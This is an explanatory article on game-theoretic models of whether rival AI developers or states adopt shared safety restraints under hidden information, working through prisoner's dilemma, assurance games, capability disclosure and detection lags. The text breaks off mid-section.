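# Game-theoretic models of how several parties respond to a shared safety measure when they hide information from each other

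## The problem: joining a safety measure without knowing what the others will do

Some safety measures protect people only if several rivals adopt them. If one company slows the development of a risky technology while its competitors carry on, it falls behind and the risk stays roughly the same. Pauses, speed limits and outside inspections can all be shared safety measures, meaning burdensome restraints or checks whose benefit to each party depends on how many others adopt them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides models of when rivals will adopt or refuse such measures. When the parties hide information from each other, the models are harder to solve but closer to real negotiations.

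Suppose a government asks five developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) to accept the same limit on how fast they develop new models. Each must answer on the same day without seeing the other answers. A company that accepts gives up revenue and perhaps its competitive position. If all five accept, they gain time for safety work. If only four accept, those four take the losses and gain very little. The case is invented, but in the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any single company from slowing down alone.

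### What the parties hide

Private information is what a party knows about itself and the others do not. It can concern capability, such as how close a company's next model is to completion and how much computing power the company can use. It can concern beliefs, including how likely the company's leaders think a disaster is, which may differ from what they say in public. It can also concern preferences, such as how much profit the company would give up for safety and how much it would mind a rival succeeding in its place.

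A company may also hide its actions, for example by accepting the limit and then secretly training a large model. Game theorists call this a hidden action. A rival that doubts a company's stated capability will want test results before it signs, whereas a rival that fears secret training will want inspections afterwards. Beliefs and preferences are harder to check by either method because there is nothing physical to examine.

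### Two games with the same choices

The effect of hidden information is easier to see after a case without it, in which two companies each choose either to restrain themselves or to race, meaning develop at full speed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff from racing alone, R from joint restraint, P from a joint race and S from restraint while the other races. A joint race is then the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone.

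In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, R is larger than T, so each company prefers to restrain itself if it expects the other to do so. It still does better by racing if it expects the other to race, so joint restraint and a joint race are now both Nash equilibria. Joint restraint therefore depends on the companies having enough confidence in each other, rather than on overcoming a temptation to cheat.

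A party's estimate of the danger can decide which of these games it is in. A 2026 online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates when racing alone is worse than joint restraint. Joint restraint counts as zero, W is the value of winning the race with a system that stays under control, D is the size of the loss if the winner loses control of it, and q is the probability of that loss. A party that races alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which falls below zero once q exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Two companies with identical preferences would therefore disagree about whether racing alone beats joint restraint if one put the danger at 5% and the other at 20%. The essay uses one estimate of the danger for both sides and concludes that an agreement is feasible in the game-theoretic sense. That conclusion does not directly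 apply to companies that have different estimates and cannot see each other's.

### Types, beliefs and Bayesian equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same difficulty in nuclear war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a fight that neither wanted. The version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) starts with an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night, each of whom may shoot only because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling points out that partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the joint assets are in the same position. In his first models, both players knew the chance that the other would attack irrationally. Small chances left the peace intact, but a chance above a critical level made attack certain. Harsanyi (1967),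 in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, provided a general method for players who lack such knowledge.

What company A does depends on what it thinks B wants, on what A thinks B thinks A wants, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this infinite regress with an imagined lottery. Before play begins, chance assigns each party a type, the hidden facts that determine how it ranks outcomes or what it can do. Every party knows the probabilities in the lottery but sees only its own result. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out about it. A firm's type includes all of these, so it covers the firm's beliefs as well as its finances.

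A strategy in such a game is a rule that assigns an action to each type a party could be. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each party, whatever its type, chooses the best action given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

A party's type can include its capabilities, beliefs and preferences. Harsanyi notes that not knowing a rival's resources can count either as not knowing what its actions will achieve or as not knowing which actions are available to it, and that both reduce to not knowing payoffs. He treats unseen moves separately, as imperfect information. A model of secret training must therefore specify who sees what and when, as well as each party's type.

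The most questionable assumption is that everyone knows the same lottery. Companies that have read the same research and still disagree about the danger may hold beliefs that no single set of probabilities could produce. Harsanyi extended the theory to such cases, but most of his analysis relies on the shared lottery, as does the example below.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two types of company. A cautious company gets its highest payoff from joint restraint. A committed racer has the same payoffs, except that it gets 5 rather than 3 from racing alone.

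| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious party restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Cautious party races | 3 | 2 |
| Committed racer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Committed racer races | 5 | 2 |

A committed racer races whatever the other party does. Two committed racers face a prisoner's dilemma, and two cautious parties that know each other's type face an assurance game.

Suppose a cautious party doesn't know which type it faces and believes the other will show restraint with probability p. Its expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p ≥ 2/3. A cautious company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint will therefore still race.

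The figure of 2/3 comes from comparing the losses from two mistakes. A company that races against a restrained rival gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A company that restrains itself against a racing rival gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. Schelling derived the same rule for surprise attack, where holding back makes sense only while the odds of an attack are smaller than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. Here that ratio is one to two, so the chance that the rival races must stay below 1/3. A measure that reduced the loss from restraining alone would lower the confidence a cautious company needs, even if it had no effect on a company committed to racing.

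With five companies, the requirement is much stricter. Suppose that a single defector ruins the measure, so the left-hand column applies only if all four rivals restrain themselves, and that the lottery draws each company's type independently. A cautious company still needs a probability of at least 2/3 that nobody else races. If it gives each rival the same chance r of restraint, it needs r⁴ ≥ 2/3, so r must be at least about 0.90. The minimum would be about 0.82 with three companies and 0.96 with ten.

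Five companies can therefore all race even when all of them are cautious. Suppose each company is cautious with probability 0.85 and all of them know this probability. Even if every cautious company planned to restrain itself, the chance that a given company's four rivals would all do so is 0.85⁴, or about 0.52. Restraint would then bring an average payoff of 2.09, and racing 2.52. Racing is the best choice for every type, so all five companies race in the only Bayesian equilibrium. Yet in 44% of draws all five are cautious, and each gets a payoff of 2 when all could have had 4 by restraining themselves.

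If the probability that a company is cautious rises to 0.95, the chance that all four rivals are cautious is about 0.81, and there is an equilibrium in which every cautious company restrains itself. There is still an equilibrium in which every company races, since no company gains by restraining itself alone. Better information about types makes restraint possible, but the cautious companies still have to expect it of each other.

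Much of this depends on the rivals choosing independently. If all four were sure to choose alike, perhaps because they relied on the same evidence about the danger, a probability of 2/3 would again be enough. Whether independence is realistic depends on what the parties are hiding. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) defends independent types in a model of two states deciding whether to arm, arguing that many costs and benefits are specific to a country or its leader. Independence could also hold for a company's finances or its founder's ambitions, but it is less likely to hold for the company's reading of published safety research. The assumption that one defector makes the whole measure fail is also extreme. Some measures still partly work with fewer members, and some agreements bind only when enough parties join.

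The example is too optimistic in one respect, because it has only two types. Baliga and Sjöström let the cost of arming vary continuously and keep it private. A state arms if its cost is no more than (1 − p)μ + pd, where p is now the chance that the other arms, μ the gain from arming alone and d the loss from being the only one unarmed. Suppose, for illustration, that μ = 0.1, d = 12 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The 1% of types with costs below 0.1 arm whatever the other state does. A 1% risk of facing such a state leads 2.2% of types to arm, which raises the share to 3.6%, then to 5.3%, and so on until every type arms. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of types with costs of c or less. If low-cost types are rare enough, the condition fails, and for a small μ there is an equilibrium in which some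 states stay unarmed. They contrast this with an earlier model by Kydd, which has separate greedy and security-seeking types and in which the presence of a few greedy states does not give the others a reason to arm. How finely a modeller divides the types can therefore determine whether a very small chance of a committed racer is harmless.

### What a model is for

Models like these can explain conduct, guide the design of a measure, or predict who will join it. Schelling wanted to explain whether mutual fear could lead rational people into a war that none of them wanted, and one coherent model is enough to show that it could. Showing that it did in a given case takes more evidence, because different motives can produce the same conduct. Five companies may race because each is committed to racing, or because each is cautious but distrusts the others. Telling these cases apart requires evidence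 of what the companies believed, or of what they did once somebody reassured them.

An adviser can often compare designs without knowing the exact payoffs, as long as the better design stays better across the plausible range. But the adviser needs to know which game the parties are in. Baliga and Sjöström find that non-binding talk before the decision can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if states that would arm regardless are rare enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same talk achieves nothing. Evidence about the parties' preferences therefore matters, as do trials of the design in experiments or comparable agreements.

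Prediction is the most demanding use, because it needs numbers for the payoffs and beliefs as well as a reason to expect one equilibrium over another. In the example with a 0.95 chance of caution, both restraint by the cautious and racing by everyone are consistent with the model. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) gives conditions under which doubt about payoffs leaves only one equilibrium in games that otherwise have several. Even when a game has only one equilibrium, people may not play it. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle on constant defection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The mathematician John Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single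 one, so the result did not show that defection would be irrational in a single round. His objection defends the theory, but a forecaster still has to decide in advance which game five companies are playing. To test a forecast, someone must write it down before the companies answer and then score it against a simple guess, such as that none will accept.

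## One-shot models: which game is it, and what does hidden capability change?

A forecaster has to weigh the value of winning against the harm from a disaster to predict which game the rivals are playing. The simplest models do this in a one-shot game, where all parties choose once, at the same time. In some of these models, everyone knows the payoffs and each other's strength, while in others capabilities are hidden, which changes how much risk the parties take.

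### When racing alone pays

The research organisation RAND's report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each want to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the harm from dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country's expected payoffs are as follows.

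| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Accelerating against a rival at baseline raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, while acceleration itself subtracts c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c and an assurance game if (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The extra chance of winning is then worth 2. If c is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 from joint restraint. If c is 3, accelerating alone yields 5, so joint restraint becomes an equilibrium.

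A joint race is an equilibrium in both cases. Once its rival has accelerated, a country will lose c whatever it does, so it accelerates too and restores its even chance of winning. This follows from the strong assumption that both countries lose c even if the careful one wins, which means that restraint by one country alone does nothing for safety in this model.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Their two states either race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields) or pause to maximise safety. The winner's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be larger than 1.

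Racing makes a state more likely to win but not certain to. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the safety level of a racing state (here 0.85), and σ the amount of technological uncertainty. Writing b for (1 − s)/σ, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−b)),

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

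(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(b) − 1).

The left-hand side is a winner's expected loss from a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would both destroy the prize and harm the winner. The right-hand side reflects how much racing improves the odds of winning and how much winning matters. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first condition holds once C reaches about 1.6 and the second once it reaches about 8.9. Both states race below 1.6, face an assurance game between the two values, and pause whatever the other does above 8.9. The RAND model cannot produce this last outcome because one country's restraint never lowers the danger in that model.

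With σ at 0.2, the two values fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then improves the odds less. If one state leads by 0.3 in capability and σ is 0.1, the leader pauses for any positive C, while the other state races until C reaches about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". An adviser who wanted a moratorium then would need to concentrate on the state that is behind.

Each paper's model can produce either conclusion, although the titles suggest opposite ones. The result depends on how large the disaster is compared with the advantage of winning, which neither paper measures. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk and brought a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, joint restraint between equals would need a C of 2.9 rather than 1.6. They also argue that states increasingly see the danger as serious,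 citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but a poll of Americans doesn't measure how a head of government would weigh a risk of catastrophe against falling behind China. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The model's definition of a pause is also odd. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, and does so safely. A real moratorium would leave nobody with superintelligence while it lasted, so its value to each side could be higher or lower than it is in the model.

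### Does the name of the game matter?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the essay that set the danger threshold at W/(W + D), responds to two writers who think an agreement would collapse. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that either side could break out of a treaty too easily, because a lead of months might prove permanent. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build those and hold them in reserve, whereas a country that gives up AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds a controllable system.

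The essay replies that the harm from losing doesn't enter the threshold. This is correct, because the threshold compares racing alone with joint restraint, and a party doesn't lose to its rival in either case. Fear of losing, however great, therefore cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

A reader commenting on the essay objected that winning may be worth far more than the essay assumes. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. If the gain from winning were as large as the loss from disaster, the threshold would be 50% rather than 10%. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run Anthropic and xAI, have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Whether that puts them above the threshold depends on how much they value winning, which outsiders can't observe.

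The better reply is that the parties are in an assurance game, but each still needs enough confidence in its rival's restraint before it shows restraint itself. The essay's payoffs determine how much confidence it needs. Let L be the loss to a party whose rival wins with a system under control, and suppose that two racing parties have equal chances of winning. A party that races against a restrained rival loses qD − (1 − q)W compared with joint restraint. A party that restrains itself against a racing rival loses (1 − q)(W + L)/2 compared with racing too. As in the earlier worked example, the confidence it needs in its rival's restraint is the second loss divided by the sum of the two losses.

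If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and L equals W, a party that puts the danger at 20% needs to be 44% sure of its rival. At 11% it needs to be 90% sure, and at exactly 10% it needs to be certain. Putting the danger only slightly above the 10% threshold therefore helps little. Ash's fear also matters here. If losing to the rival is three times as bad as winning is good, the party that puts the danger at 20% needs to be 62% sure instead of 44%.

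The essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part, so the two sides disagree less than its title implies. Aschenbrenner and Ash doubt that anyone could create enough trust when a secret project might decide the outcome, and a payoff table can't show that they are wrong.

### Hiding capability

Trust is harder when a party doesn't know how strong its rival is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this problem in an early and influential paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its system works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hits everyone.

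A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Going from full safety to none adds 1 to a team's score, so a reckless team can beat any careful one if µ is 0.5, while capability usually decides the race if µ is 4.

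Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, and the reasoning is easiest to follow with two teams.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** Both teams then choose the same safety, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so its expected payoff rises by esε/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance when es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the formula is µ/(en).

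**Each team knows only its own capability.** This is a Bayesian game in which a team's capability is its type. Suppose both teams choose safety in proportion to capability, so that a team with capability x chooses kx and scores (1 − k)x. Lowering safety by ε lets it beat rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher than its own. This adds ε/((1 − k)µ) to its chance of winning, and each extra win is worth ekx. It also reduces the team's expected payoff by ε times x/µ, the chance that it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e). Weak teams therefore take the most risk, because they are less likely to win anyway and so lose less by lowering safety.

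**Everyone knows every capability.** Now only the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for a payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

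If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The second team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which brings the scores level, and the leader wins the tie. The second team's payoff from losing is half of 0.4, or 0.2. If it cut its safety further it would win, but its payoff would be just under 0.2, so it has no reason to. The leader would like to be safer, but any extra precaution would let an even less safe rival win. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could take every precaution.

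The same example shows how a measure can work by changing what the parties compete for. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to a pledge by every company to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If all of them pledge half, and the losers value the donated half as much as winning it themselves, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader's safety doubles to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%. If the money went to causes the companies cared about less, the improvement would be smaller.

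Armstrong and colleagues compare the three cases by averaging the risk over all the capabilities that teams could be randomly assigned. For two teams, their formulas reduce to those below, and the last four columns give the risk when e is 0.5.

| What the teams know | Average risk of disaster | µ = 0.5 | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(2e), or 0 if µ ≥ 2e | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
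| Their own | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ < 1 + e, otherwise (1 + e)²/(3µ²) | 78% | 56% | 19% | 5% |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(3e) if µ < e, otherwise e/µ − e²/(3µ²) | 67% | 42% | 23% | 12% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition, which Armstrong and colleagues present as an example of information doing harm, but it is also the least realistic. They defended it in 2013 by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI was to build, so nobody could tell whether they had the right resources. A company that already sells frontier models knows a good deal about its own position. The practical question for such a company is whether it would be safer if rivals could also see each other's capabilities.

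Whether public or private information is safer depends on µ and on the level of enmity. When companies keep their capabilities private, the danger comes from weak winners. A weak company wins only if its rival is also weak, and the probability of that is inversely proportional to the square of µ. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close contests, whose probability is inversely proportional to µ and so falls more slowly. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67 and more dangerous above that. At the maximum enmity of 1, public information is never safer than private.

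Publishing capabilities lowers the risk when the parties are far apart in capability and raises it when they are close, which the averages don't show. Suppose that µ is 1, e is 0.5 and the stronger of two companies has a capability of 0.9. If capabilities are private, it chooses a safety of 0.6 whoever it faces, and there is a 40% chance of disaster. If capabilities are published and the rival's is 0.3, the rival can't catch up, so the leader can take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. If the rival's is 0.85, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

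### When luck also decides the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the rest of the two-party model and let a party with the lower score win some of the time. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first party wins with probability

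exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time at m = 2 and 98% of the time at m = 20. In the limit as m grows, the highest performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the leader's safety then becomes Δ/e, as in the original model.

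They find that ignorance of all capabilities is always at least as safe as private information, and that whether private or public information is safer depends on m. In a simulated race with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, private information is more dangerous when m is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when m is above 6.

The reason is how much a party gains by cutting corners. A slight improvement in score helps a party most when the two are level, raising its chance of winning by m/4 times the improvement. If both know they are level and m is high, they sacrifice safety to get that improvement. If m is lower, the same sacrifice raises their chances much less, so both quickly become more careful. A party that doesn't know its rival's capability must consider all possible rivals, most of whom are not level with it, so a fall in m changes its choice more slowly. Weak parties with private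 information keep taking risks, and they win more often when luck plays a larger part in the race. Disclosure would show many of them that they are too far behind for corner-cutting to be worthwhile.

This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result for the limit of infinite m. For µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, their formulas give an average risk of about 49.5% under both private and public information, so the simulated race is almost exactly at the point where the two are equally risky in the limit. At high but finite values of m, public information is riskier. With a larger µ or more enmity, it is riskier in the limit as well. With a much smaller µ and less enmity, it is safer even in the limit. High decisiveness is therefore necessary for disclosure to do harm in these models, but it isn't always sufficient.

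A company or government needs an estimate of m to use the result, but cannot measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how sure researchers are about what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and the project went ahead with less regard for safety. The change may have come from decisiveness or from the war, which had spread over the same years.

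Their other historical cases are suggestive at best. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a race that disclosure could have calmed. But Soviet leaders had deliberately exaggerated their progress, and the model does not allow for bluffing. Their example of the opposite effect is the 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite, which revealed a close rival and started the space race. In both cases they show that a government hurried, but they do not measure how much more likely an accident became.

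The model implies that publishing the results of AI developers' capability tests would not always improve safety. Publishing them would probably help if one company were well ahead, or if nobody could tell which line of research would succeed. It could do harm if two companies were almost level and both believed a few months' work would decide which of them won.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. If both parties run risky tests along the way, each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take fewer precautions. If nobody knows either party's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, then each party takes three quarters of the precautions it would take if only the winner's system were dangerous, provided that those precautions fell short of full safety. This version seems closer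 to an industry in which several companies deploy powerful systems at the same time.

### More competitors

Most of these results are for two parties. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always increases the danger if capabilities are public or unknown. With µ at 4, enmity at 0.5 and public capabilities, the average risk is 12% for two teams and 27% for five. More teams can make the race slightly safer if capabilities are private and matter a great deal. With the same µ and enmity but private capabilities, the risk falls from 4.7% for two teams to 4.0% for five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak, and only weak teams cut corners on safety.

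That exception depends on each new team bringing its own talent and money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a fixed pool of resources split among more firms. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who is known for a model that forecasts negotiations.) Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry spends more in total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

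They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The RAND model has a joint race for much the same reason, since a country that holds back alone still suffers the downsides of acceleration. A company's heavy investment in AGI is therefore poor evidence that its warnings of catastrophe are insincere.

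The critical number also matters for limits on computing power, a widely discussed restraint. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also reduce the risk of disaster, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Once the number of firms passes the critical number, the effect on risk reverses. A cap on resources could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many.

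### What a single round leaves out

In a one-shot game everyone moves at once, so nobody can respond to what anyone else does. It therefore makes no difference whether a company trains a dangerous model openly or in secret. Inspections that catch cheating have no value in such a game, and a threat to resume racing can't deter anyone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach their equilibrium by each cutting safety a little in reply to the others, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself. We also can't learn much about real magnitudes from these models until somebody puts estimates into them, as Gan's calibration tries to do.

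Abraham and colleagues take a first step beyond the single round. In their repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does the countries earn interim returns on their investments. Let r be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. If each country commits itself to one pace for good, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

(1 − r)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r(C − F),

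where C now stands for the interim return from joint restraint and F for the return from accelerating alone. In the earlier example with c at 1, the bracket equals 1. If r is 0.9, restraint must bring an interim return at least 0.11 higher than acceleration does. That may be a lot to ask of AI companies, for which faster releases usually mean more revenue.

Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Suppose both start at the baseline pace, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat can sustain the agreement as long as joint restraint brings better interim returns than a joint race. But Abraham and colleagues assume that each country sees what the other did in the previous round, so a country that cheats gains only one round's advantage. A company that could hide a training run for longer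 would gain more. Calculating how much more requires a model that includes the passage of time and delays in information, such as those of Fudenberg and Koh.

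## Models over time: late detection and doubt about a rival's intentions

A company that breaks an agreement gains more the longer its rivals take to respond. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University published two preprints in 2026 in which companies watch each other and respond over time. In both models, each of two companies earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Both models also include a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

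*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a company that stops developing can never start again. The danger comes from development itself, so the danger ends once both companies stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets a company change its development speed at any time, and the danger comes from having systems more capable than existing safety work can handle.

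### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, each company advances at the same fixed speed until it stops. The hazard depends on the leading company, and it stays constant or rises as the technology advances. In the simplest version, a company's profit grows at rate α from its own development and shrinks at rate β from its rival's.

A company whose rival has already stopped can raise its future profits at rate α by carrying on, but this exposes them to the hazard, λ, so it stops once λ reaches α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither company ever continues past this point if each sees immediately when the other stops and both are known to be rational. They use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each company's plan to be its best choice after every possible course of events and so rules out threats that it would not carry out.

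The proof works backwards from the ceiling. If one company has already stopped when the other reaches the ceiling, the other stops too, because more profit no longer justifies the risk. If both are still developing at the ceiling, either can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop at once. Continuing would be worse than stopping even if the rival made no further progress, and the rival would in fact keep developing. Both companies therefore stop. The same reasoning works for more than two companies, since each one that stops knows that the others will see it and follow.

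This result is more hopeful than those of the assurance games in the earlier sections, where both companies racing was always an equilibrium. In those games a company had to choose without seeing its rival's choice, but in this model it can stop first and lose almost nothing. Because stopping is permanent, the rival has no reason to suspect a trick.

But the ceiling can be dangerously high. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, per unit of time. When both companies develop, each one's profit grows at only α − β, or 0.25, so both would be best off if they stopped together when the hazard reached 0.25. That happens after 0.56 time units, with a 12% chance of disaster by then. In equilibrium they keep developing until the hazard reaches 0.5, after 2.29 time units, with a 53% chance of disaster by then.

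Between those two dates the companies are in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by carrying on whatever the other does. After the ceiling they are in an assurance game. The type of game can therefore change as the technology becomes more dangerous, even if no one's preferences change. Perfect inspection solves only the later problem. Stopping earlier would require a way to punish a company that carried on, and a company that has stopped for good cannot do that.

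### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next let the news of a stop arrive after a random detection lag, the time between one party changing its conduct and its rival learning of it. To isolate the lag's effect, they start after the ceiling has been reached. The hazard is constant at 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and companies discount future profits at a rate r of 0.1. If the news arrived instantly, both companies would stop immediately.

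If a company's current profit is 1 and both companies stop now, each keeps that profit forever, which is worth 1/r = 10. If both race forever, profit grows at 0.25 but disaster is certain to come eventually, and the payoff is 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18. A company does worst if it stops and its rival never does. Its profit then shrinks at rate β while the hazard continues, and the payoff is 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74.

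A company that stops first gets between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival learns of it. With an average lag of 4 time units, stopping first is worth 2.19. With an average lag of 15, it is worth 1.18, the same as racing forever. In general, this critical lag is (λ − α + β)/(rα). If the average lag is longer than that, a race that never ends becomes an equilibrium, because neither company gains by stopping first. An immediate joint stop is still an equilibrium too, so slow detection can lead to ruin but does not guarantee it.

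If the lag is shorter than the critical value, every equilibrium in this example ends with both companies stopping. Each may still wait for the other to stop first, because the second to stop ends up with slightly better technology. This war of attrition tends to be short, because the second company can gain an advantage only during the lag, while waiting puts both at risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that once the lag is short enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

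The formula also shows that companies tolerate later detection when the hazard is higher. If no company stopped, disaster would soon end the race, so a company has less to lose by stopping first. This holds only if everyone agrees on how high the hazard is.

### A rival that may never stop

So far, each company has known that its rival would stop if it saw the company stop. Fudenberg and Koh then add a "crazy" type that never stops, much like the committed racer in the earlier worked example. Each company is rational with probability p and otherwise crazy, independently of the other, and cannot see the other's type. Despite the name, a company that believed the hazard was below α would behave the same way.

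Rational companies can end the race either by stopping at the same moment, without waiting for news, or by having one stop first and the other follow when it hears. Which of these is possible depends on the level of trust, meaning the probability that the rival is rational. With an average lag of 4 and the other numbers as before, trust levels fall into three zones.

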